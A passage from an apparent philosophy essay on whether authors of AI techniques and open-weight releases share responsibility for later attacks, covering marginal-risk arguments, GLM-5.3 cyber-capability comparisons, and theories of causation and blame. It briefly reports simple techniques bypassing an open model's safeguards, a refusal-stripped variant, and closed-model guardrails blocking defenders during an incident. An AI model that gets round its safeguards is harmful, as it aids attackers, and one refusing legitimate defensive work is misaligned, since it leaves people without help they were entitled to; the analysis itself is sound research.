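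Judging each new model against earlier releases is especially risky for open weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with previous open-weight releases as a basis for approving new ones, because a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model but nobody can effectively withdraw an open one. If ten closed models turn out to be too dangerous together, their providers can restrict some of them, but if the models are open, the risk can fall only if defences improve or the models become less useful to attackers.

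### Whether a release adds anything to what is already public

Developers often defend a release by saying that the information in it is already public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts a version of this argument, that an open model adds minimal risk if it replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. That condition is much stricter than being public, since most people couldn't make much use of a public chemistry library, for example.

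In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and made available only to selected defenders. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the detailed results. Asked to build complete, working attacks on known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that involved taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent, Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none.

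The bugs in the first test were already known, and anyone can read the code of the programs in the second. GLM-5.3 gave more people the ability to turn such information into a working attack. That is harder than getting the information, so the argument that the information is already public fails here.

GLM-5.3 probably added a good deal to the abilities of the models that an ordinary attacker could obtain. It added almost nothing on these tests to what existing models could do overall, because Mythos Preview already had the same ability. That is a better defence of the release, but attackers could not get Mythos Preview, so they could not have used it instead. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and never worked on the protected Claude models they tried. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial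 interest in this conclusion, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Releasing an open model may add to the risk of harm even when similar open models already exist. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. The researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. Models with similar average scores can be good at different things, and an attacker can use more than one.

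If open models soon match closed ones, a developer gains less by withholding a model. Estimates of how far open models lag have shrunk. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the research institute Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year. By October, the top eight models on a leaderboard from the testing company Artificial Analysis were all closed, but open models trailed by only a few months, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). But Lambert predicted in *Interconnects* in April that open models would not keep up in every area.

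Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had caught up enough to make withholding pointless. That may have been premature, given GLM-5.2's score of zero. Even a delay of a few months can be valuable if people use it. While Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos Preview, defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders who find a vulnerability before attackers do have a chance to fix it.

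### Lambert's reassessment of open models and cyber risk

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He expected a clear increase in security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in danger. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he said had reached the same level of capability. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

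A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He expected an expensive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software, and he now doubted that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting collapse.

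Black October is weaker evidence against his original view than it may seem. A disclosure means somebody found a flaw, and defenders disclose flaws so that people can fix them. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to put such a page online and get people to visit it.

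His evidence that little had changed was also weak, because attackers need time to adopt a new model, victims may not notice a break-in for months, and many never report one. The British and American warnings about real attacks with open models came in November, after he wrote both pieces, although the FBI mentioned DeepSeek's models most prominently.

Lambert's two positions are closer than the word "fine" suggests, because he accepted from the start that releasing Mythos Preview's weights would have led to more attacks. Acceleration is still an effect, and an increase in attacks that society as a whole can cope with can still ruin some of the victims. His argument is a good reply to predictions of collapse, but it does not show that such a release would have contributed nothing to the attacks that followed.

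The balance must also include attacks that open models help to prevent. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* describes an incident in July 2026 in which users of a closed model unintentionally launched a significant cyberattack. Guardrails kept other closed models from helping the defenders, but an open model did help. If a release prevents more harm than it enables, its marginal risk is negative. The release can still be a NESS cause of an attack on a particular hospital, whose patients gain nothing from the attacks it prevented elsewhere.

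## Distance in time and in number of steps

Attackers began using Artex and the newest open models within months of their release. An author whose paper is years or decades old may say that a harm is too remote to count. "Too remote" can mean that a long time passed, that many steps separated the paper from the harm, that the harm was improbable when the author published, or that nobody could have predicted it.

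Distance in time, number of steps, improbability and unpredictability often go together, but they don't have to. A landmine can kill a farmer after lying in a field for forty years, with almost no steps in between. Artex was copied, modified, connected to a model and used in an attack within a single summer and autumn. An improbable event can be quite predictable, since a casino knows that a roulette wheel with 37 pockets will stop at zero about once in 37 spins. A dust can be likely to kill the people who work with it long before anyone has reason to suspect the danger.

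### Whether time matters in itself

The main argument about time comes from public policy. Economists often apply a social discount rate, which reduces the weight of future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, argues that this is indefensible because a difference in timing is morally neutral in itself. At 5 per cent a year, one death next year would outweigh nearly 300 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit puts the figure at more than a billion, but the smaller one is absurd enough.)

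Parfit thinks people discount the future because delay tends to come with other things that do matter, such as uncertainty. If radiation escapes in 400 years, it is less likely to kill anyone, because people may have a remedy by then. That is a good reason to worry less about it now, but any deaths will matter as much as deaths today. Discounting for time instead of probability also gives wrong answers, because the probability of a harm does not fall by the same percentage every year. The chance that somebody misuses T might rise for several years as computing gets cheaper, then fall as defences improve.

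Compensating a victim in twenty years takes less money today than compensating one next year, because the money can grow in the meantime. Parfit replies that this is irrelevant if nobody will pay, perhaps because nobody will be able to tell which injuries a policy caused. Usually nobody will compensate the victims of a published technique either.

Another defence of discounting appeals to special ties. Parents may put their own children first, and perhaps a community may similarly put its children's generation ahead of remote descendants. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* defends discounting with reasons of this type ("delta" is the economists' symbol for a discount on time alone). In a talk on the same argument, Mogensen points out that one can care more about nearer people without thinking that later people have a lower moral status.

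Parfit gives two replies. First, such ties should level off, since it is hard to see why the fifteenth generation should concern us more than the sixteenth. Second, special ties don't excuse grave harms, and this reply matters more for people who publish early work. A government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but it may not move its nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. The patients in the hospital are strangers to T's author whether the attack comes next year or in thirty years. Even if they weren't, the tie would give the author a reason to help them, not permission to endanger others.

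Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save people. In his main example, someone trapped in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people Lloyd has asked would stop the first. He also cites a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which the median respondent thought a programme that saved 100 lives this year was as good as one that saved 324 lives a hundred years from now. But in the same survey, 64 per cent said that a death from pollution in a hundred years was just as bad as one next year. Lloyd answers that a death can be equally bad even if the duty to prevent it is weaker.

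Even if Lloyd is right about rescue, it doesn't follow that programming a missile to kill people in seventy years is less wrong than programming it to kill them in five days. His view also wouldn't help most authors in AI. Frederick's median answer implies a discount of about 1.2 per cent a year, so a harm three years after publication would keep more than 96 per cent of its full weight.

The dispute is only about how much a later harm should count in a decision. Neither Parfit nor Lloyd holds that an act becomes less of a cause as the years pass, and the landmine example suggests that it doesn't. Legal time limits on claims don't imply otherwise, because they have practical purposes, such as avoiding trials after the evidence has gone.

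### Moore on causation that fades

The number of steps is harder to dismiss. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues in *Causation and Responsibility* that causation comes in degrees and "peters out" along a chain. *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (Beebee 2013) describes and criticises this view. On Moore's account, a cause gets weaker in proportion to the number of events between it and its effect. Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for a company's losses today, but too many events lie in between for it to count as a cause alongside a more recent event, such as a breach of contract that revealed the company's trade secrets.

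The best argument for Moore's view is how much it would explain. No court traces responsibility back forever, and if causation fades, courts have a reason to stop that does not depend on policy or convenience. Fading would also explain why someone who drives a killer to the scene usually bears less responsibility than the killer, since the drive is further from the death than the shot. And it would give T's author a defence: the paper was a cause of the attack, but a faint one after the laboratory, the variant and the attacker.

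Beebee's main objection is that nobody can count the events. A wedding is one event, but it contains the vows and the signing of the register, and the vows contain each word. Likewise, "Laboratory A trained a model" describes one event or many millions of small adjustments to its weights. If steps diluted causation, T's contribution would shrink whenever someone described the training in more detail. At most, Moore can order causes along a single chain. He can't compare distances along different chains, which a court would have to do to treat defendants consistently.

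The examples also conflict on how long causation can last. People readily talk about the effects of the Industrial Revolution on the present. A tribunal in New Zealand hears Māori claims about harm from government policies and practices going back to the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. Yet Moore thinks causation can fade in less than an hour. In his example, a streetcar driver speeds early in the journey, so the car reaches a certain spot just as a tree falls on it and injures a passenger. Beebee argues that no measure could let causation last 170 years in one case and run out within an hour in another.

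A better explanation of the streetcar case is that the injury had nothing to do with what makes speeding dangerous. Speeding makes collisions more likely, but it doesn't make a tree more likely to fall on the car, because a slower streetcar might have reached some other tree at the wrong moment. So the driver is not responsible for the injury, even though the speed contributed to it. This explanation doesn't require claiming that the causal link had become too weak to count.

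The argument for the all-or-nothing view is that causation does not have to weaken along a completed chain. T and Laboratory A's computing power were together enough to produce the model, and the model and the attacker's act were together enough to produce the harm. The hospital's computers went down just as completely as they would have after a shorter chain. Wright (2014), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, objects that Moore relies on his own intuitions and tries to turn every moral limit on legal responsibility into a fact about causation. Under the NESS test, those limits remain moral ones, and people have to argue for them openly.

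Moore also thinks causes can differ in size, so that if two attackers wound a victim, the one who causes more bleeding is more of a cause of the death. This is plausible when both contributions are of the same kind, like two techniques that save different amounts of money, but it is much less clear how to compare unlike contributions. Beebee notes that a hard punch transfers more energy than a gentle stab with a sharp knife, but is not for that reason more of a cause of death. Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* adds the puzzle of comparing a large, unnecessary contribution with a small, necessary one. Suppose T supplied nine-tenths of a laboratory's savings but had a substitute, while a short piece of software supplied the rest and had none. The blog post concludes that asking which was more of a cause makes no sense. That seems right unless the question specifies what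 the comparison is for. T supplied more of the savings, but withholding the software would have done more to prevent the harm.

Beebee grants that other accounts of degrees of causation may do better, including one that Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees designed for dividing legal responsibility. But Moore's proposal is probably appealing because long causal chains tend to be unreliable, which is a matter of probability.

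### Long paths and many paths

Suppose T will lead to an attack only if five things happen in turn: a laboratory adopts it, the laboratory releases the model, someone removes the model's refusals, an attacker finds the variant, and the attack succeeds. If each has a probability of one half once the previous ones have happened, the probability of all five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. But the number of steps alone doesn't determine the probability. If each step had a probability of 90 per cent, the probability of all five would be 59 per cent, which is higher than that of a single step with even odds.

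A release can also open many paths to harm at once. If a thousand people use a model independently and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a serious harm, the chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one serious harm is about 63 per cent. A large number of paths can also offset the low probability of each long one. If a hundred independent paths each require five steps, and each step has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one path leads to harm is about 96 per cent.

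These figures depend heavily on the paths to harm being independent of one another. If all hundred paths require Laboratory A to release its model, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it will, the total probability of harm can't exceed 50 per cent, however many people are waiting to use the model. Shared steps are therefore good places to prevent harm. Users' risks can also depend on a shared situation. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a situation in which all thousand users would cause harm, and none would otherwise, the expected number of harms is still one, but the chance of any harm is only 0.1 per cent.

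Harm can become easier to predict as the number of users grows, even though each user remains unpredictable. An author may not know which of a thousand strangers will misuse a model but still have good reason to expect that one of them will. Deepfake variants of open image models have been downloaded almost 15 million times. If there were one serious harm for every 100,000 downloads, that would mean about 150 in total.

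All these probabilities apply before anyone knows what will happen, so they bear on whether to publish. That decision also requires comparing them with the probabilities without T, because T adds less if a substitute is likely. Once an attack has happened by way of T, the paper contributed to it, whether the chance beforehand was 3 per cent or 63 per cent.

### Calculus, the transistor and where to stop

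If steps and years don't weaken causation, a chain of NESS causes runs back a very long way. T's author used calculus and ran experiments on computers full of transistors, so Isaac Newton, the inventors of the transistor, and whoever taught them arithmetic also contributed to the attack on the hospital. Anyone who holds the all-or-nothing view has to accept this. The result is less strange than it sounds, because contributing to a harm doesn't by itself make someone answerable for it. But then something other than having contributed must distinguish T's author from Newton.

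Tracing harm to an earlier act doesn't always reduce responsibility. Katz (1994), in *Proximate Cause in Michael Moore's Act and Crime*, discusses a New York case about Decina, a man with epilepsy who had a seizure at the wheel and ran over several children. He was not acting during the seizure, so the court looked back to when he started driving, knowing that he might have one. Moore approves, and says that a court may search any point in time for a voluntary act with the required guilty mind, provided that the act was also a close enough cause of the harm. Similarly, a developer who releases a tool that can spread by itself can't escape criticism by pointing out that nobody could control it when it did the damage.

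Three limits on responsibility seem worth considering. The first is whether the work was *specific* to the harm, meaning it helped much more with harms of that kind than with other things. The second is whether its author could have foreseen such a harm. The third is the work's *share in the risk*, meaning how much more likely it made harms of that kind.

| Early work | Specific to the harm? | Foreseeable to its author? | Share in the risk |
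|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's calculus | No | No | Very little, since Leibniz also had it |
| The transistor | No | No | Large, unless others would soon have invented it |
| Technique T | No | Probably | Depends on how likely T* was |
| The variant without refusals | Yes | Yes | Depends on which other variants were available |

If we count only contributions that are specific to the harm, we exclude calculus and the transistor, but we also exclude T, a cheap way to train models, because doctors and criminals can both use it. This standard is too lenient on people who publish general techniques, since they may add more to a risk than someone who writes a narrowly harmful tool that nobody uses.

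A foreseeability test excludes Newton but not necessarily T. Whether it excludes T depends on how precisely the author had to foresee the harm. Almost any scientist can foresee some misuse, but none can predict which hospital will lose its computers. According to *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), judges have not agreed on how precise the foresight must be, though a defendant can be guilty if the general type of harm was foreseeable but the exact route to it was not.

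A person can foresee a harm and help to cause it without doing anything wrong. Katz gives the example of a woman who puts a large dog bowl marked "Killer" outside her door, which leads a burglar to choose the identical flat across the porch. She has done nothing wrong, even if she knew her neighbour would suffer for it. Similarly, a hospital that improves its own security may lead attackers to target another hospital instead.

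The test of share in the risk excludes a paper if a substitute was certain to appear just as soon. On its own, the test would still implicate the inventors of the transistor, since a hospital's computers depend on transistors. It works better combined with foreseeability, so that T's author is judged by how much they should have expected publication to add to the risk of attacks like this one. Newton had no reason to expect his work to add to that risk. Someone who published a general technique may have had good reason to expect it, and specificity still helps as evidence, because misuse is easier to expect when a work has few other uses.

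Philosophers and psychologists have proposed a related limit called *robustness*. A link between an act and an outcome is robust if the act would still have led to the outcome in many different circumstances. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a fragile link with a chain of events drawn from a legal case, *Regina v. Faulkner*. A lit match ignites a cask of rum on a ship, the ship burns, and an insurance executive is ruined and commits suicide. If almost any detail had been different, the match would not have led to the suicide.

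T's link to the attack on this hospital is just as fragile. If the attacker had searched for a model on another day, they might have attacked a different hospital, or none. But T's link to attacks of that kind may be very robust if thousands of people can use the models built with it. The risk an author took by publishing depends on this second link, and the many coincidences that led to one victim show only that the first link is fragile.

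### How people judge longer chains

Psychologists have tested whether people treat remote contributors more leniently. According to Cheung and colleagues, work published by Neele Engelmann and Michael Waldmann in 2022 found that people consider an action more permissible when a longer causal chain leads from it to the harm, because the harm seems less likely and the person seems less able to foresee it. Their earlier paper, *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* (2021), reports three experiments with 1,302 participants in total. The experiments varied the number of steps between an action and its outcome, and how strongly each step led to the next.

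Longer chains and weaker links both led to milder judgements, but the effects were small once the experiments controlled for factors that earlier studies had mixed up with distance. Whether the person knew that the action and the harm were connected made a much bigger difference. Engelmann (2022) explains in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment* that a chain can make the connection between action and harm seem weaker, so people think the person was less able to foresee the harm and judge them more leniently.

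Cheung and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added a step to stories about violent crime. In one story, Adam tells Ben to attack Veronica. Some participants read that she died of her injuries, and others that she survived with a damaged leg, which later caused a fatal fall down the stairs. Among 256 participants, the extra step slightly lowered ratings of how far the two men caused the outcome and how much punishment they deserved. It accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in each rating that the other factors left unexplained, and it had no clear effect on blame.

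In a later study with 384 participants, the stories also specified whether each man had intended the death. The extra step then had no significant effect on ratings of cause, blame or punishment, though participants thought it made the death harder to foresee. Cheung and colleagues suggest that knowing someone's intention overshadows the effect of distance, because a person who intends an outcome must have foreseen that it was possible. Researchers whose early work contributes to harm rarely intend that harm, so distance might affect judgements of them more than it affected judgements of Adam and Ben, but these experiments did not test judgements of researchers.

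Grinfeld and colleagues tested robustness with a game. A player throws a dart, and the ring it hits determines whether a computer rolls one, two or three dice. The player wins if the total is at least six, which happens in 1 out of 6 rolls of one die, 26 out of 36 rolls of two dice and 206 out of 216 rolls of three. A better throw therefore makes winning both more robust and more probable, so later experiments kept the probability constant. For example, a drug that cures 60 per cent of patients in any conditions has the same overall success rate as one that cures everyone in half of conditions and 20 per cent in the rest, but the first drug is more robust. People still held players more responsible when the link was more robust. When the researchers compared ratings of responsibility with ratings of how strongly the throw caused the result, robustness raised only the ratings of responsibility.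 That fits the view that a fragile link reduces responsibility without making the act less of a cause.

Such results help predict how a jury or the public would react, but people can agree and still be wrong. Ziano (2021) describes earlier research in which people regarded indirect harm as more moral than direct harm. For instance, sawing through the branch that holds up a swing is less direct than pushing the person off it. But if both acts have the same aim and cause the same injury, it is hard to see why sawing the branch should be more excusable. People also misjudge causal chains in ways unrelated to morality. In an experiment by Keshmirian (2024), 320 people rated a cause in the middle of a chain as more powerful than the same kind of cause outside one, which departs from the normative standard for such judgements.

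There is also a reason not to apply the lenient judgements to early work. People judge long chains more leniently largely because they believe length makes a harm less likely and harder to foresee. That may be true in the crime stories, which have one attacker and one victim, but it can be false for a model with a hundred thousand users. Each path from the model to a harm is long and unlikely, but with so many users the author should expect some harm to occur.

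## Other people's free choices between the work and the harm

An author who should have expected some harm can still point out that other people chose to cause it. This defence does not depend on distance, because it would be just as available if the attacker had learned T from the author in person and shut down the hospital's computers an hour later.

Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* gives the best-known form of the principle that a person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and a later harm. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, gives an example in which someone lights the fuse of a bomb and leaves it outside a victim's house, but the wind blows the fuse out. A passing arsonist relights it, and the bomb kills the victim. The victim would have lived if nobody had planted the bomb, but under Hart and Honoré's principle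 the person who planted it is not guilty of murder.

The principle requires the second person's act to be free and informed. Relighting the fuse would not have been a free act if someone had threatened the arsonist, or an informed one if someone had told him it was a firework. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, quotes a further condition, that the second person "intended to exploit the situation" the first one created. A smoker who relit the fuse by dropping a cigarette would not meet it. The attacker in the hospital example meets all the conditions, since nobody forced or deceived them and they deliberately exploited a downloadable model. If the principle is right and applies outside the law, it seems to clear both T's author and Laboratory A.

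### Two readings of a broken chain

The principle could mean that the earlier act is no longer a cause of the harm, or that it is still a cause but the person who did it is not responsible. Hart and Honoré write that the later act "negatives causal connection", which suggests the first reading.

That reading is hard to accept in the case of the bomb. If a spark from a neighbour's bonfire had relit the fuse, few people would deny that planting the bomb helped to kill the victim. If an arsonist relights it instead, there is a second person to blame, but the same explosive does the same damage. Under the NESS test, planting the bomb is a cause in both cases. Likewise, Laboratory A had already used T to train its model when the attacker decided to act, and the attacker's decision could not change that.

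One defence of the first reading is that a free choice starts a new causal chain. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, reports Moore's objection that people choose for reasons, and that their reasons and decisions have causes like everything else. Simester agrees, but thinks the important question is whether the earlier person caused the choice. He compares an adult's decision to the path of a ping-pong ball dropped into a turbulent stream that later divides in two. Whoever drops the ball decides where it enters the water but can't control which channel it takes, because so many other things push it around. Someone who gives another person an opportunity usually has as little control over what that person decides.

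This may be true of decisions, but early works seldom contribute to harm by persuading anyone. T gave the attacker a means rather than a motive. Even if the attacker had decided to attack a hospital before hearing of any model, T would still have helped make the attack possible.

Simester regards the rule about free choices as a moral and legal rule, not a finding about causation. He bases it on the principle that one person's deliberate choice should not be able to make someone else guilty of a crime. In one case he discusses, an estate agent lawfully put up a "For Sale" board, and a competitor then put up another on the same property. It was an offence to display a board alongside another one, so the competitor's act made the first agent an offender. The House of Lords quashed the first agent's conviction.

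This reason applies mainly to criminal law, because a conviction marks someone as a criminal. Courts in tort cases often ignore the rule. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out for two hours and left a client's front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole possessions, and the decorator was liable for the loss. In *Kennedy (No. 2)* (2007), a criminal case, a man prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who then injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the man's manslaughter conviction because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision. Simester accepts that the rules on causation may differ between the two branches of law. But the facts about who contributed to what can't depend on which court hears the case, so the second reading is better.

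Kaiserman finds some truth in the first reading too. It sounds odd to say that a person who hands over a knife *caused* the stabbing that follows, but much less odd if they used a death threat to force the other person to do it. He suggests that the threat was enough by itself to bring about the stabbing, because it left the other person no reasonable alternative, whereas handing over the knife only contributed, together with that person's decision. On this view, a free choice prevents the earlier act from being enough by itself, but not from contributing. Anyone who thinks T contributed to the attack can accept this, since T was never enough by itself.

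### What people say about intentional acts in a chain

Hart and Honoré based their principle on how people ordinarily talk about causes. People say that a dropped cigarette caused a fire, not the oxygen in the air, though the fire needed both. Judges often say they decide questions of causation by common sense. Summers explains that most legal scholars now think this phrase hides policy decisions. He would rather use experiments to find out what common sense is.

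*Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) reports two experiments in which people read about sequences of events that ended badly, then rated how far the key events were causes and how much blame they deserved. The first experiment varied where an event came in the sequence and whether it was an intentional action, an unintentional action or a physical event. People rated intentional actions as more causal and more blameworthy than the others, and gave later events higher ratings than earlier ones. In the second experiment, which varied intention and foreseeability, people again gave higher ratings to intentional actions, and also to actions whose results were easy to foresee.

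These results suggest that people would see the attacker, who acted last and on purpose, as the main cause of what happened to the hospital. People could still see T's author as a cause too, and the effect of foreseeability could even raise the author's rating if misuse was easy to foresee. To support Hart and Honoré, an experiment has to show that one person's choice changes how people see someone else's part in the harm. According to *Causal superseding*, Lagnado and Channon's work is part of the relatively little research that bears on this.

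Lagnado and Channon think their results fit the psychologist Mark Alicke's theory of "culpable control", which holds that people who disapprove of someone's behaviour tend to exaggerate that person's control over the result. If the theory is right, ratings of causation partly reflect blame, so they are poor evidence that the attacker's choice left the author with no causal role.

People also consider whether the earlier person chose freely. Martin and Cushman (2016) compared someone who chooses to do the right thing and accidentally causes harm with someone who is forced to do it and causes the same harm. People punished the first person more and saw that person as having a larger causal role, but did not think that person had intended more harm. A researcher who publishes in good faith has also made a choice, so appealing to free choice does not automatically favour the researcher.

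Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by the person's state of mind, but assign blame and punishment according to both state of mind and causal connection. They judged someone who tried and failed to cause harm less harshly if the harm happened anyway by some independent means than if it did not happen at all. The person's intentions and failure were the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why harm from another cause should reduce their blame. People may be similarly lenient towards an author just because there is a more obvious culprit.

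### Blomberg's two killings

In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) compares two cases to argue that one person can be fully to blame for what another freely does.

In *Lone Killer*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He fires a handgun at him, knowing the shot has an 80 per cent chance of killing him, and Mouzone dies. In *Testimony*, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's partner, whose death Omar believes was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, knowing there is an 80 per cent chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him dead.

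Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally responsible for both killings:

1. People directly control only their own decisions and bodily movements.
2. They are also responsible for a result beyond their bodies if they are responsible for the movement, it causes the result, and it does so in roughly the way they intended and foresaw.
3. In *Lone Killer*, Stringer moves his finger, and this causes Mouzone's death as he intended and foresaw.
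4. In *Testimony*, he moves his lips and tongue, and this also causes Mouzone's death as he intended and foresaw.

Stringer has no more control over the bullet after pulling the trigger than he has over Omar after speaking. The argument assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Anyone who rejects this assumption must also say that Stringer isn't responsible for Mouzone's death in *Lone Killer*, but only for moving his finger or trying to kill.

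Omar is fully to blame as well. Blomberg rejects the "pie model", in which there is a fixed amount of blame, so more for one person means less for the other. This matters for early works because people often defend an author by insisting on how guilty the attacker is. Even if the attacker is fully guilty, we can't conclude anything about the author's guilt from that.

Blomberg answers four objections. The first is that nobody can cause another person's free act. He replies that if this were true, ordinary events such as asking a stranger for directions and getting an answer would be hard to understand. Omar can decide whether Stringer's words lead to a death, but if Stringer had used poison, someone holding an antidote could also decide whether it led to a death, and Stringer would still be a poisoner.

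The second objection is that Stringer has only second-class responsibility for Omar's act, like a drunk driver's for a crash. Blomberg thinks the driver is less to blame because he was careless, not because the fault lies in an earlier act. A driver who got drunk in order to run people over would be fully to blame for killing them.

The third objection is that a person's decision is too fragile a link. For example, Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg answers that some people are very reliable, and that a killer who uses an absurdly elaborate machine is still a killer. He thinks that robustness matters mostly because it helps people foresee results, and that Grinfeld and colleagues' experiments did not separate robustness from foreseeability.

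The last objection comes from the law. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would punish Stringer for *Testimony*. But if Stringer had used fabricated evidence to convince Omar that Mouzone was a murderer, an American court could convict him of instigating murder, even though his aim and his ability to predict Omar would be the same in both cases. Blomberg accepts that the law may have good reason to treat the cases differently, because courts can't easily find out what somebody who told the truth intended or expected. But that difficulty doesn't make Stringer less guilty morally.

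Blomberg's argument largely succeeds and shows that a free choice does not always relieve earlier contributors of responsibility. But it does not apply to most authors, because its second step requires both intention and foresight. Stringer wants a death, knows exactly whom he is talking to and has good reason to think his plan will work, whereas T's author wants nobody to be hurt, has never heard of the attacker and at most foresees that somebody will misuse the technique. In the hospital example, the third party could most easily resemble Stringer, if they posted the variant on a criminal forum in the hope that members would attack hospitals.

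Blomberg thinks a person can recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's free wrongdoing, and be responsible for it but less than fully to blame. He says this is plausible and does not argue for it at length. He cites Holly Smith's case of a doctor who negligently fails to tell a colleague that the usual treatment for premature infants has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment and an infant suffers. Blomberg blames the doctor for the colleague's use of it. The colleague means no harm, so this case alone doesn't settle what to say about deliberate attackers. But if Omar's free choice does not protect Stringer when he acts maliciously, it is hard to see why it should when he is only reckless.

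It is less obvious what a reckless Stringer would have done wrong. Telling someone the truth about a death is normally acceptable, and so is publishing research. In *Testimony*, Stringer's purpose made telling the truth wrong. An author without such a purpose has done wrong only if they were at fault in some other way, for instance by taking an unreasonable risk. Whether they were at fault depends on what authors can foresee and what care they owe.

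### Helpers who are partly responsible

In Kaiserman's main example, *Gun Trader*, the trader's position is closer to that of someone who releases a tool. She knows that a customer is looking for a gun to kill someone. She doesn't particularly want the victim to die, but she sells the gun anyway, and the customer commits the murder.

English law would treat the trader as guilty of murder, because anyone who knowingly helps with a crime is guilty of that crime, however small the help. American courts have applied similar rules to a person who held a thief's baby during a theft and to one who brought lunch to a maker of illegal liquor. Kaiserman objects that such rules convict people of crimes others committed. He would create separate offences of contributing to a harm, with longer sentences for larger contributions. Under his proposal, the trader would be guilty of knowingly contributing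 to a death and only partly responsible for it.

A helper can contribute to a harm even if it would probably have happened anyway. In *State v. Tally*, an Alabama case from 1894, four brothers rode to the next town to kill a man. Tally learned that someone was sending the man a warning by telegram, and told the operator not to deliver it. The brothers found the man and shot him. The state couldn't prove that the warning would have saved him, but the court held that depriving him of "a single chance of life" was enough.

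Kaiserman reads this as a finding about causes. The brothers' determination alone did not make the death inevitable, but together with Tally's interference it did. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks instead that Tally's help was redundant and therefore not a cause. Kaiserman's view is more convincing, since help that removes a real chance of escape is not redundant. An author whose work had a likely but uncertain substitute contributes to later harm in a similar way, but Tally is far more to blame because he knew about the brothers' plan and acted to help it.

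Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by how close it came to being enough for the harm by itself, compared with the other causes. A cause's share is the probability of the harm given that cause and the background conditions, divided by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the causes.

Suppose one person sells a killer a gun and another finds the victim, with the killer's determination taken as given. Guns are easy to get, but the victim is well hidden. If the death is 10 per cent likely given the sale and 90 per cent likely given the help with the search, the seller's share is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10 per cent, and the searcher's is 90 per cent, which seems reasonable.

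Suppose the victim is also easy to find, so that both probabilities are 90 per cent. Each helper's share is then a half, although the killer hardly needed either of them. The formula compares the helpers with each other, not with what would have happened without them. An author whose technique had a near-certain substitute could therefore get a large share because everyone else was replaceable too. The shares also depend on how finely we divide the causes, which was Beebee's objection to Moore. If we count Laboratory A's data and its computing power as two causes instead of one, T's share shrinks.

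So the formula is not a reliable way to work out an author's responsibility, though the general idea that people can be partly responsible doesn't depend on it. Kaiserman also separates the size of a contribution from how culpable it was. He ranks intending a harm as worse than knowing it will happen, and knowing as worse than ignoring a risk of it. Someone who contributes little but intends harm may therefore deserve more blame than someone who contributes a great deal by accident.

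### Supplying everyone and knowing no particular wrongdoer

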